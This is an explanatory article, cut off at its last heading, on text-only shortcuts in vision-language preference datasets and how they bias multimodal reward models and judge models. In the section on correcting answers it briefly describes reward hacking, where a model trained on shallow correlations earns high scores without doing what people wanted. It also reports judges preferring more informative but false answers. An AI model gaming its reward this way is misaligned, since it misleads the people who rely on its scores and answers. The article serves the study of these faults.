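# Dataset bias and text-only shortcuts in vision-language preference data for reward models

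## What preference pairs, reward models and text-only shortcuts are

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. These models hallucinate, meaning that their answers mention things the image does not support. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the faults that still make the models unreliable, along with poor counting and a weak grasp of spatial relations. One common remedy is to collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a multimodal reward model, which scores each answer. Developers then use the scores to steer the model that writes the answers. The score is supposed to depend on whether the answer fits the image. With several widely used datasets it need not, because the wording of the two answers is often enough to tell which one the dataset marks as better.

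### One pair, and the loss it goes into

A preference pair consists of an image, a question about it, two answers, and a label recording which answer an annotator, human or machine, preferred. For example, the image might be a photograph of a dog asleep on a red sofa, with the question "What is the dog doing?" One answer is "The dog is sleeping on a red sofa." The other is "The dog is sleeping on a red sofa, next to a tennis ball." The photograph shows no tennis ball, so the annotator marks the shorter answer as preferred.

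In *The Devil Is in the Details*, the central study of the bias, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) write v for the image, q for the question, a¹ and a⁻¹ for the answers, and y for the label, which is 1 or −1 and identifies the chosen answer. They write t = (q, a¹, a⁻¹) for all the text together. The main issue is how well t alone predicts y. In the sofa example, it shouldn't. If a tennis ball were added to the photograph, the longer answer would become true and say more than the other, so the label might well flip, but a model given only the text couldn't detect the change because the text would be the same.

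A reward model is a function r(v, q, a) that returns one number. To build theirs, Li and colleagues took InternVL2-8B, an existing vision-language model, cut off the layer that produces words and put in its place a linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a score. The model scores each answer separately, without its rival. The comparison happens only in the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, and for that the field relies on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write a⁺ for the chosen answer and a⁻ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

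P(a⁺ beats a⁻) = σ( r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v, q, a⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v, q, a⁻) )

If both answers get the same score, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's weights until chosen answers lead by a wide margin on average.

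The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions give identical preference probabilities if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So a score of 7 for an answer about one photograph and a score of 3 for an answer about another do not show that the first answer is better. The image v is also an input to r, but the loss does not require r to use it. A function that ignores the photograph and still gets the gaps right has the same low loss as one that checks for the tennis ball.

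Researchers usually test a reward model by computing pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap is ignored, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. Li and colleagues also define text-only versions of both formulas, in which the scorer receives the question and the answer but no image. Pairwise accuracy computed with this scorer is called text-only accuracy. Training a model without images shows how well the text alone predicts the label, while removing images only at test time shows how much of the model's apparent skill came from the text.

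### Scores, verdicts and implicit rewards

A reward model that outputs a score can be used in reinforcement learning, where the answering model (the "policy") writes answers, receives scores and shifts towards answers that score well. In the standard setup, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for moving away from the policy's starting point. The penalty discourages the policy from producing answers unlike those the reward model trained on, which it can't score accurately. Scores can also be used to select answers without training the policy further. In one such method, best-of-N selection, Li and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and kept the one with the highest score.

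A judge model, by contrast, is a vision-language model that takes the question, the image and one or more answers, and states in words which answer is better or what grade an answer deserves. Judges often replace human annotators. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, supplied the preference annotations for VLFeedback, the largest of the three datasets that Li and colleagues study, with 79,258 training instructions and four answers to each. Judges also grade final results. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to grade the answers that their reward models selected. The labeller and the grader are therefore related models, and if both are biased toward the same wordings, the grades will not reveal it.

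Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the reinforcement-learning problem just described and note that its best solution has a known form. For a prompt x, an answer a and the starting model π_ref, the ideal policy is

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp( r(x, a) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a normalising sum over all possible answers, far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

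r(x, a) = β log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. The resulting loss contains only the probabilities of the policy and of the starting model, so one can train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* was about text, but the formula also applies to images if x stands for the image and the question together. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training as the method's advantages.

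In DPO, an answer's implicit reward is how much more probable training has made it relative to the starting model. In the sofa example, training lowers the probability of "next to a tennis ball". The policy can do this by using the photograph, which shows no ball, or by avoiding "next to" phrases in general. Both reduce the loss, and DPO has no separate reward model to inspect.

### When text evidence becomes a shortcut

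Text alone often gives valid evidence of an answer's quality. A reward model should score an answer lower if it is garbled, dodges a plain question or replies to a different one, whatever the image shows. A model without the image will beat 50% on pairs that contain such answers, so text-only accuracy above chance is not a fault by itself.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) drew a similar distinction for a text task in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. A system that sees only half of the input may succeed by using background knowledge about the world, which they consider defensible, or statistical irregularities in the dataset, which they do not. A text-only shortcut is a rule that uses such irregularities to predict the preferred answer from the question and answers alone, and it stops working when the pairs are made differently.

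POVID, another dataset that Li and colleagues use, shows how such a rule comes about. Its rejected answers were made by injecting hallucinations into standard answers, often as descriptive details that the question never asked for. A model can then succeed by treating unrequested detail as a sign of a bad answer. The tennis-ball pair follows this pattern, which recurs thousands of times in the dataset. This shortcut works very well on held-out POVID pairs. But when Li and colleagues slightly edited both answers in one case, neither the reward model with the image nor the one without it scored the right answer higher. This single hand-made example explains the mechanism but doesn't show how often such failures occur.

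A preference dataset can contain text-only shortcuts even if every pair is labelled correctly, so checking pairs one at a time for errors won't reveal them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) stress that the artefacts in the text data they studied don't make any particular example wrong, and that the problem is how the examples are distributed.

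Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, calculated how selectively discarding data can make a feature predict a label. Suppose a feature, such as an unrequested detail, initially occurs equally often with the labels "preferred" and "rejected". If the people or programs making the data discard a share s of the preferred cases with that feature, 1 − s preferred cases remain for every rejected one, so the feature predicts "rejected" with probability 1/(2 − s). That probability is 67% when s is 0.5 and 91% when s is 0.9. Gardner and colleagues claim only that many human biases produce data that looks as if annotators had discarded cases this way.

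More data from the same source does not help, since a larger sample only estimates the figure, 1/(2 − s), more precisely. It also makes ever smaller biases statistically significant. A model can exploit the correlation on test data from the same source but will fail where the correlation is absent. This is why it matters so much in this field whether a test is same-dataset, using held-out pairs from the training dataset, or cross-dataset, using pairs from a dataset built in another way.

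Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that any single feature that predicts the label in a language-understanding task is spurious. That is too strict for reward models, because they should give gibberish a low score. Their argument about biased sampling doesn't depend on this claim.

Knowledge of the world does not fit neatly into either category. *HNC* (Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2023) generated false captions for photographs by swapping single details, and some of these captions could be identified as likely false from the text alone. Moving a colour from one object in the scene to another produced captions about purple dogs. Changing the number of sofas in a living room produced captions that a model could doubt without seeing the picture, because living rooms usually have one sofa. *HNC* used a text-only language model to measure this problem while refining the rules for choosing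 replacements. The model's accuracy was about 66% under loose rules and about 58% under strict ones. Doubting a caption about a purple dog is sensible without the picture, and the habit will transfer to most other collections of ordinary photographs. It becomes a fault when the picture does show a purple dog and the model's score does not change in response.

The cross-dataset criterion also depends on an assumption by Li and colleagues that their datasets, though made differently, all favor faithful and helpful answers, so that some common way of reading the input predicts the label in all of them. This is plausible for hallucinations, since whether an image contains a tennis ball doesn't depend on the annotation guidelines. It is less obvious for style. If the annotators of one dataset wanted brevity and those of another wanted detail, a rule about length would fail to transfer even though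 it described a real preference in each dataset.

### Where the method of withholding an input comes from

Researchers were testing models on incomplete inputs well before anyone trained multimodal reward models. In visual question answering, a model answers short questions about photographs. *VQA* (Antol, Agrawal and colleagues, 2015), which introduced one of the most widely used datasets for the task, reported 57.75% accuracy for its best network and 50.39% for the network's counterpart without the image. People who answered without the image scored 40.81%. The samples differ and the scoring required an exact match, so the gap between people and the network calls for some caution. A likely reason for the gap is that people could only guess from general knowledge (bananas are yellow), while the network had also learned which answers were common in this dataset.

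*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how strong those habits were. The answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, because the annotators could see the photograph when they wrote their questions, and people seldom ask about a clock unless they can see one. A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87% on those questions. When Goyal and colleagues gave most questions a second, similar image with a different answer, the accuracy of a question-only model trained on the old data fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. The accuracy of the strongest model that received images fell by almost as much, from 60.36% to 54.22%.

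Natural language inference is a text-only task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Workers in a hurry had written contradictions by adding "not" or "nobody", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose, which also made them longer. Some habits came from the instructions, whose worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The margins were widest where people had written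 the hypotheses themselves, but they found no clear rule linking how a dataset was built to how well its hypotheses alone predicted the labels.

Gururangan and colleagues also used the blind classifier to split the SNLI test set into examples it got right and examples it got wrong. They then ran three full models, which were given the premise as well, on each part. The best model scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second. Li and colleagues later made the same split with reward models.

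Machine-written data can also reveal its labels through text alone. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses. It scored 72% on SNLI's test data and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. This complicates the definition of a shortcut, because a rule learned from one dataset worked even better on another. GPT-4 had most likely picked up the crowd workers' habits or arrived at similar ones. A cross-dataset test can reveal a shortcut only if the makers of the two datasets had different habits, so a text rule that works on both may be sound evidence or may just reflect a habit they share.

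## How the making of comparison pairs marks the text

A preference dataset needs a better and a worse answer to every question. Developers get such pairs by inserting errors into a good answer, correcting a flawed one, ranking the answers of several models, or pairing a reference answer with a single model's output. These methods solve labelling problems, but they can also leave consistent differences in wording between chosen and rejected answers. Researchers have measured some of these differences and only inferred others from how the pairs were made.

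### Inserting errors into a good answer

If two models answer a question about a photograph, both may be wrong, and the label then records only which answer is less bad. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, avoided this by starting from answers they took to be correct. They drew 17,000 random examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a collection of questions and answers for training vision-language models, and used the existing answers as the chosen ones. They then had GPT-4V create the rejected answers by rewriting each chosen answer so that it no longer matched the image. The method and the dataset are both called POVID.

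GPT-4V had to make each caption false while keeping its main meaning. The prompt suggested adding objects that often appear in such scenes but are absent from this one, changing the number of things or the relations between them, and altering attributes such as colour. For questions that call for reasoning, GPT-4V wrote the correct answer as a reason followed by a result. It then wrote a second version with an error in the reason, and changed the result only if the error required it. Both versions have the same layout, so the layout doesn't reveal which one is correct.

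Zhou and colleagues print two captions for a picture of two men in a small boat with a television on board. In the original, one man stands, the other rows, and a man in a headscarf watches the television. In the false version, GPT-4V gave the men fishing poles, made the standing man sit and fish, had both men watch the television, and mentioned the poles again in the last sentence. Much of the remaining text is identical. The original has 89 words and the false version has 107.

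The fishing poles may also mark the text in a less obvious way. They are far more common in small boats than televisions are, and the prompt asked for typical objects like these. A person who had not seen the picture and went by common sense would probably choose the false caption. A trained model could instead learn that in this dataset the more typical object marks the rejected answer. In *HNC*, the collection of altered captions with the purple dogs, the false captions tended to be implausible, so a habit learned from one dataset could lead to wrong choices on the other. This is an inference from the prompt and one printed pair.

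The chosen and rejected answers also have different authors. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLHF-V* that ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote most LLaVA-type instruction data from textual annotations of the images, which introduced hallucinations. Some of POVID's "correct" answers are therefore probably false as well. In those pairs, checking against the photograph finds errors in both answers, while a rule about inserted details still picks the one labelled "chosen".

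GPT-4V's insertions create the shortcut described earlier, in which unrequested detail marks the bad answer. The sofa example shows how slight edits to both answers could defeat the reward models that Li and colleagues tested. The photograph shows a red sofa with two cushions. Suppose the true answer becomes "The dog is sleeping on a red sofa with two cushions" and the false one "The dog is sleeping on a blue sofa". A rule that penalises unrequested detail now selects the false answer, because it depends only on whether extra detail is present, not on whether that detail is true.

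Results on whole test sets are consistent with the one pair that Li and colleagues edited. The reward model they trained on POVID, with images, ranked all 400 held-out POVID pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 60.0% on VLFeedback and 47.8% on RLHF-V, the latter being indistinguishable from guessing on 400 pairs.

Some evidence suggests that POVID pairs are still useful. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, with DPO on the rewritten answers alone. Its score on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that are not in the picture, fell from 66.8 to 39.6. Its score on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, barely changed, from 85.90 to 86.04. A model that had only become more reluctant to mention extra objects would show this pattern, because reluctance improves captions but does little for yes-or-no questions.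 But the captions had not become empty, since the model's score for detailed descriptions on another benchmark rose from 53.4 to 60.1 with the full method, which adds a second training stage with noisy images. The model may well have learned both restraint and somewhat closer attention to the picture from the pairs.

### Correcting a model's answer

Yu and colleagues instead collected answers from Muffin, a vision-language model, and asked human annotators to rewrite only the passages that the image did not support. The corrected text became the chosen answer and Muffin's original the rejected one. Their dataset, RLHF-V, began with 1,400 prompts, and the version that Li and colleagues used has 5,665. In the original set, the corrected answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Of the corrections, 41.2% concern objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers, and the rest concern attributes,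 actions and other matters.

The reason for this procedure was that annotators often can't agree on a ranking when two long answers have different merits and different mistakes. Yu and colleagues also had shortcuts in mind. They describe the difference Y between a preferred and an inferior answer as a sum:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is the behaviour that people really prefer, such as staying true to the image. Y_s is shallow bias, meaning features that correlate with the label but are unrelated to human judgement, such as certain words appearing more often in chosen answers. Y_n is linguistic variance, the many ways of saying the same thing. A model should learn Y_p. Learning Y_s leads to reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing what people wanted. Y_n slows learning without biasing it. Yu and colleagues claim that correction puts the feedback directly on Y_p and excludes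 Y_s and Y_n.

The claim is convincing for Y_n, because the two answers share nearly all their words, but it is harder to accept for Y_s. Every rejected answer comes from Muffin, and a single model tends to repeat its mistakes. If Muffin often invented a person in the background, annotators would often delete that person, and a mention of someone in the background would come to predict rejection. Less variance makes every regular difference easier to learn, including the unwanted ones. The dataset's training method also gives extra weight to the corrected passages, and therefore to any regular pattern in the corrections.

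Length is one such regularity. Li and colleagues found that the chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. Since the uncorrected passages are the same in both answers, the extra words must come from the corrections. Deleting an invented object shortens a text, so it isn't obvious why corrections would lengthen it. Perhaps annotators tended to replace short false statements with longer, more exact ones. In that case the extra words are partly Y_p, real improvements that also add length. A model can still learn to reward the added length instead of the improvements.

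### Ranking the answers of several models

When comparison pairs are drawn from a pool of model answers, nobody edits the text. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) contains 82,400 instructions, each answered by at least four models drawn at random from a pool of 12 vision-language models. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The answer with the higher average rating in each pair counted as chosen, and tied pairs were dropped. Four answers make up to six pairs, and the whole dataset has 399,400 pairs.

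A text-only shortcut can arise here when an answer's style indicates which model wrote it and that model's identity predicts the label. Li, Xie and colleagues report average ratings that show the link between model and label: 4.70 for GPT-4V's own answers, 3.95 for the next model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 2.35 for the last, MMICL-Vicuna-13B. They caution that GPT-4V may have favoured answers like its own. Such favouritism matters for labelling in general, but the shortcut can arise whether or not the high ratings were deserved. The higher-rated model is not always the larger one, since the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 averaged only 3.06, well below the 7-billion version.

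The first step, recognising the author from the text, is an assumption, though a plausible one for models that differ so much in training and in fondness for detail. An example with invented figures shows how the two steps combine. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 80% of the pairs, and a text-only model can tell which answer is the stronger model's in 95% of them. It always picks the answer that it attributes to the stronger model. It is right if it identifies the author correctly and the stronger model won, and also if it mixes up the authors and the weaker model won:

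0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

So it reaches 77% without seeing a single image. With p for the stronger model's win rate and q for the recognition rate, the general formula is

accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

The right-hand form shows that the advantage over guessing is a product, so it is zero if either the two models win equally often or their styles are indistinguishable. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the second case by sampling the competing answers from the same model.

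The figure of 77% assumes that a text-only model mistakes the authorship equally often whichever model wins, which may not be true. A weaker model's answer probably wins most often when it resembles the stronger model's work, and those are the pairs in which a text-only model would mix up the authors. Its accuracy would be 85% if all its mistakes about authorship were in pairs that the weaker model won, and 75% if they were all in pairs that the stronger model won.

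VLFeedback draws its responses from twelve models instead of two, which makes the shortcut harder to learn. If each model is drawn equally often, the rule "GPT-4V wins" applies to only one pair in six. To do well on the rest, a text-only model would need a rough ranking of the other eleven.

Li, Xie and colleagues also ran two experiments that help show how much the label depends on which model wrote the answer or how long the answer is. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat, one of the twelve models, with DPO on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer was always chosen, and separately on pairs in which the longest answer was always chosen. Before this training, the model scored 1439.1 on the perception part of MME, a benchmark of visual skills. Always choosing GPT-4V's answer lowered the score to 1210.0, and always choosing the longest answer lowered it to 1333.5, whereas training on the actual ratings raised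 it to 1539.6. The ratings therefore seem to contain more information than the answer's author or length. The comparison is a little unfair to the GPT-4V rule, because training on it led the model to write detailed answers where MME requires a fixed format. The additional information in the ratings also need not come from the image, since some faults of an answer are visible in its text.

Human annotators do not remove the problem. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) selected 30,000 prompts and had more than 50 people rank the answers over two months, which produced over 120,000 pairs. For questions about images, the answers always came from the same four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B. If one of these models is better than the others, careful annotators will prefer its answers more often, and its style will predict their verdicts. Zhang, Zhao and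 colleagues criticize MM-RLHF for this, but they argue from its design and say only that it "potentially" introduces a spurious correlation. The four models are probably closer in quality than VLFeedback's twelve, which would bring p nearer to one half. Measuring the effect would require each model's win rate and a classifier that predicts from an answer's text which model wrote it.

MM-RLHF also contains other types of pairs because of how its annotators handled ties. When all the answers to a prompt were equally poor, an annotator supplied a correct one, so the preferred answer in these pairs is always a person's and the rejected one a model's. When the answers were equally good, an annotator created a rejected answer by adding deliberate errors to one of them, as GPT-4V does in POVID. Both methods could leave their own traces in the text, and the size of those traces would depend on how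 often ties occurred.

One decision in MM-RLHF does make text-only prediction harder. Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept questions with nearly the same wording because they came with different images and called for different answers. This makes it harder to guess an answer from the question, much as the paired images of Goyal and colleagues did in visual question answering, but it does not address each model's writing style.

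### Setting a reference answer against one model

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, trained their reward model on public preference data, including VLFeedback, and on new pairs. They built the new pairs from fine-tuning datasets that already had an answer to each prompt, on material such as charts, textbook diagrams, medical images, geometry and traffic videos. These reference answers were the candidates for "chosen". The team's own vision-language model, IXC-2.5, then wrote several answers to each prompt. For general questions and text-heavy images, GPT-4o compared these answers with the reference, and an answer it judged worse became the rejected one.

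In these pairs, IXC-2.5 wrote every rejected answer and none of the chosen ones. The reference is always the chosen answer, so p is 1 in the formula above and the text-only accuracy equals q. A model that recognises IXC-2.5's style 95% of the time would get 95% of the labels right, compared with 77% in the pooled example. This is the extreme case of the selection Gardner and colleagues describe. The data exclude every pair in which IXC-2.5's answer was as good as the reference or better, so the discarded share s is 1 and the style predicts rejection with certainty.

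How recognisable the style is depends on the reference answers. If the reference answer in a chart dataset is "42" and IXC-2.5 answers in full sentences, telling them apart is trivial. Telling them apart is harder if the references read like a chat model's output. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute a style bias in this data to the single source of rejected answers, again arguing from the design of the data.

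They rightly limit the criticism to the general and text-rich parts. For mathematics and instruction following, Zang and colleagues wrote programs that check IXC-2.5's answers against known solutions and assign the labels. If a correct and an incorrect answer both come from IXC-2.5, its style doesn't indicate which is correct.

Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the reward model would not learn to equate length with quality. Because the filter doesn't also remove pairs in which the chosen answer is much shorter, it could create a bias toward short answers. For example, if the chosen answer is longer in 60 of 100 pairs and shorter in the rest, and the filter removes 30 of those 60, the chosen answer is longer in only 30 of the remaining 70 pairs (43%). A model would then do better by picking the shorter answer than the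 longer one.

### Counting the longer answers

The table lists the five collections and their likely traces. "Counted" means that someone has published figures for the dataset, and "inferred" means that the trace follows from the design but no such figures have been published.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the answers | Source of the labels | Likely trace | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | About 17,000 pairs | Chosen: existing LLaVA-Instruct answers. Rejected: GPT-4V's false versions | The construction itself | Added details and greater length in rejected answers | Length counted; details observed in examples |
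| RLHF-V | 1,400 prompts at first; 5,665 in the version used for reward models | Rejected: Muffin. Chosen: the same text with human corrections | The construction itself | Greater length in chosen answers; Muffin's recurring mistakes in rejected ones | Length counted; recurring mistakes inferred |
| VLFeedback | 82,400 instructions; 399,400 pairs | At least four of 12 models per instruction | GPT-4V's ratings | Style of the highly rated models; somewhat greater length in chosen answers | Length and ratings per model counted; recognisable style inferred |
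| MM-RLHF | 30,000 prompts; over 120,000 pairs | Four fixed models for images, three for video, plus human additions to break ties | Human rankings | Style of the stronger models; signs of human writing and editing | Inferred |
| IXC-2.5-Reward, new pairs | Prompts from 17 named datasets and some in-house data | Chosen: mostly reference answers. Rejected: IXC-2.5 | GPT-4o, or a checking program | IXC-2.5's style in rejected answers, outside the program-checked parts | Inferred |

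Length is the easiest trace to measure. Li and colleagues report that the chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A program that always picks the longer answer would therefore be right about two times in three on RLHF-V, three times in five on VLFeedback and one time in three on POVID. Whether the chosen answer tends to be longer depends on how the pairs were made. GPT-4V's insertions in POVID usually made the false answer longer, while the annotators' corrections in RLHF-V usually made the true one longer.

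A reward model that had learned only "longer is better" from RLHF-V would get 31.5% of POVID's pairs right, but the one that Li and colleagues trained on RLHF-V, with images, got 75.0%. Always choosing the shorter response would get at most 68.5% of POVID's pairs right, and the model trained on POVID got them all right, so neither model can have relied on length alone.

Li and colleagues checked this more directly with reward models that received no images. They removed examples from each test set until the chosen and rejected answers were each the longer one equally often. The models' accuracy fell slightly but remained far above chance, so most of what they had learned from the wording was something other than length. For POVID, the unrequested details are a good candidate. Li and colleagues do not identify such a pattern for VLFeedback or RLHF-V, and they doubt that anyone could find and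 remove all such patterns by hand, since people may miss some even when looking for them.

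## How human and model annotators bias the labels

In POVID and RLHF-V, the way the pairs are constructed determines which answer is labelled better, but VLFeedback used a judge model to decide and MM-RLHF used people. If annotators favour a certain kind of wording, that wording will predict the label, even when one model wrote both answers and nobody edited them. Suppose a model describes the sleeping dog once in one sentence and once in three, and the extra sentences are sometimes true and sometimes false. If the judge always picks the fuller description, a reward model can use the amount of detail as a text-only shortcut.

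Judge models usually work from a list of criteria. Few receive a reference answer, meaning a correct answer to compare the others with, although DT2IT-MRM supplies one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual criteria include accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. A judge can assess all of these except accuracy from the text alone.

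### How much the image changes a judge's accuracy

Zou and colleagues ran judge models on two benchmarks in which people had marked the better answer. MLLM-as-a-Judge contains 7,756 pairs of answers from six models. VL-RewardBench contains 1,247 pairs, and its makers kept only cases on which several smaller models had failed. Each judge did the task with the images and without them, and the difference is its image reliance score:

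image reliance score = accuracy with the image − text-only accuracy

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o got 66.45% of the pairs right with the image and 65.46% without it, a gain of 0.99 points. On VL-RewardBench, it got 61.12% right with the image and 57.92% without it, a gain of 3.20 points. The six judges tested gained at most 2.89 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 4.02 on VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-1.6-34B did a point worse on MLLM-as-a-Judge with the image than without it.

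Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are nearly blind to images, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. A judge can get about the same number of pairs right with and without the image, but not the same pairs. Out of 100 pairs, it might get 66 right with the image and 65 without it, with only 31 in common. The image would then have changed 69 verdicts, but the image reliance score would still be 1. The score measures how much the image helps on average, so finding out how the image affects the verdicts requires looking at particular kinds of pairs.

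### Favouring the answer that says more

In one of the pairs, the question is the name of a park shown in a photograph. One answer correctly states that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on the bench. People preferred the first answer. The judge model picked the second, although when asked the question directly, it replied that the picture doesn't show the name.

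To measure how common this is, Zou and colleagues first had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the one that goes further beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o received the question and both answers without the image, had to ignore correctness, and couldn't declare a tie. Human raters who also saw only the text agreed with GPT-4o on 91 of 100 sampled pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94 of 100 from VL-RewardBench.

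Zou and colleagues then split each benchmark according to whether people had preferred the more or the less informative answer. Informativeness bias is the difference between a judge's accuracy on the two parts:

informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where people preferred the less informative answer

The table gives results for MLLM-as-a-Judge, with accuracies in per cent and biases in percentage points. A dash marks a figure that Zou and colleagues do not report.

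| Judge | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer | Accuracy where people preferred the less informative answer | Informativeness bias | Bias with answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 33.7 |
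| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | – |

When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o was right only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Phi-4-multimodal had an unusually low bias of 29.5 points. Among the judges that Zou and colleagues also tested with answers of equal length, the bias ranged from 31.6 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 60.6 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. Both figures are from VL-RewardBench.

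These figures imply that GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in 85.3% of the pairs where people also preferred it, and in 73.7% of the pairs where people preferred the other answer. Since people preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs, GPT-4o picked the more informative one about 82% of the time, compared with 68% for people. A program that always picked the more informative answer would therefore get about 68% of the labels right, slightly more than the 67.63% that Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most accurate of the eight judges tested, got right.

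Zou and colleagues also discarded pairs until people preferred the less informative answer in half of those that remained. The judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. This adds no new evidence, since GPT-4o's accuracies on the two kinds of pair, 85.3% and 26.3%, average 55.8%, but it shows how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. Zou and colleagues consider the balanced mix a better reflection of real performance. It is a better test of whether a judge checks the facts, but if people usually prefer the fuller answer, it understates how often the judge will agree with them on ordinary pairs.

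A judge that chose answers at random would have no informativeness bias, so a low bias doesn't by itself show that a judge is good. Phi-4-multimodal picked the more informative answer in 68.6% of the pairs in which people did and in 60.9% of the pairs in which they didn't. This 7.7-point difference is smaller than GPT-4o's 11.6, so Phi-4-multimodal's choices depended even less on what people had preferred and were closer to guessing.

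### Length and other explanations

Fuller answers tend to be longer, so the judges might just be favoring length. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordy phrasing, without adding information, and kept only the pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. For the four judges tested this way, the bias fell to between 26.0 and 45.5 points across the two benchmarks, so length explains some of the effect but not most of it.

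The padding itself could have influenced the verdicts. The less informative answer was probably the shorter one in most pairs, so it was usually the one padded with repetition, and a judge might have marked it down for being tedious. The estimate of the remaining bias may therefore be somewhat too high, though tedium is unlikely to account for all of it.

GPT-4o was one of the judges in the experiment and also rated the responses' informativeness. Its blind ratings could match its verdicts because the same model produced both using similar criteria. This can't explain the large biases of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and LLaVA-1.6-34B, and the human raters agreed with more than 90% of GPT-4o's ratings.

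A weakness of this measure is that human annotators have an informativeness bias of zero by definition, because their choices are the standard. A judge that falls for a detailed falsehood therefore counts as correct if the annotators fell for it too. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in the benchmarks. In one, annotators preferred an answer that counted 27 flags along a street to one that called them too many to count, though the picture plainly shows far more than 27. Zou and colleagues corrected the errors they found before testing the judges. A correction like this moves a pair into the subset where people supposedly preferred the less informative answer, so the measured bias depends partly on the researchers' reading of the images. The split also assumes that people chose a less informative answer because it was more accurate, but some may just have liked that it was shorter.

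The image does influence verdicts, since removing it increased the informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. Zou and colleagues also report that the image helps more on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. This is the same result, because the increase in bias equals the difference between the image reliance scores on those pairs and on the rest. A small overall gain from the image can hide a larger effect on those pairs. Suppose the difference is 18.6 points for a judge that gains 2 points overall from the image, on a benchmark where the preferred answer is less informative in 32% of pairs. The image then adds about 15 points on those pairs and subtracts about 4 on the rest.

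Zou and colleagues argue that judges favour informativeness even when they recognise that the answer is wrong. Their evidence consists of individual cases, and some of them suggest a different explanation. In one, Phi-4-multimodal compared two descriptions of a black cat on a black laptop. It picked the one that called the laptop silver and criticised the other for leaving out that colour. When the model wrote its own description before judging, it got the colour right and rejected the false answer. This suggests that it had originally accepted the false detail without checking it, rather than recognising the error and preferring the answer anyway.

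### Correcting the answers before comparing them

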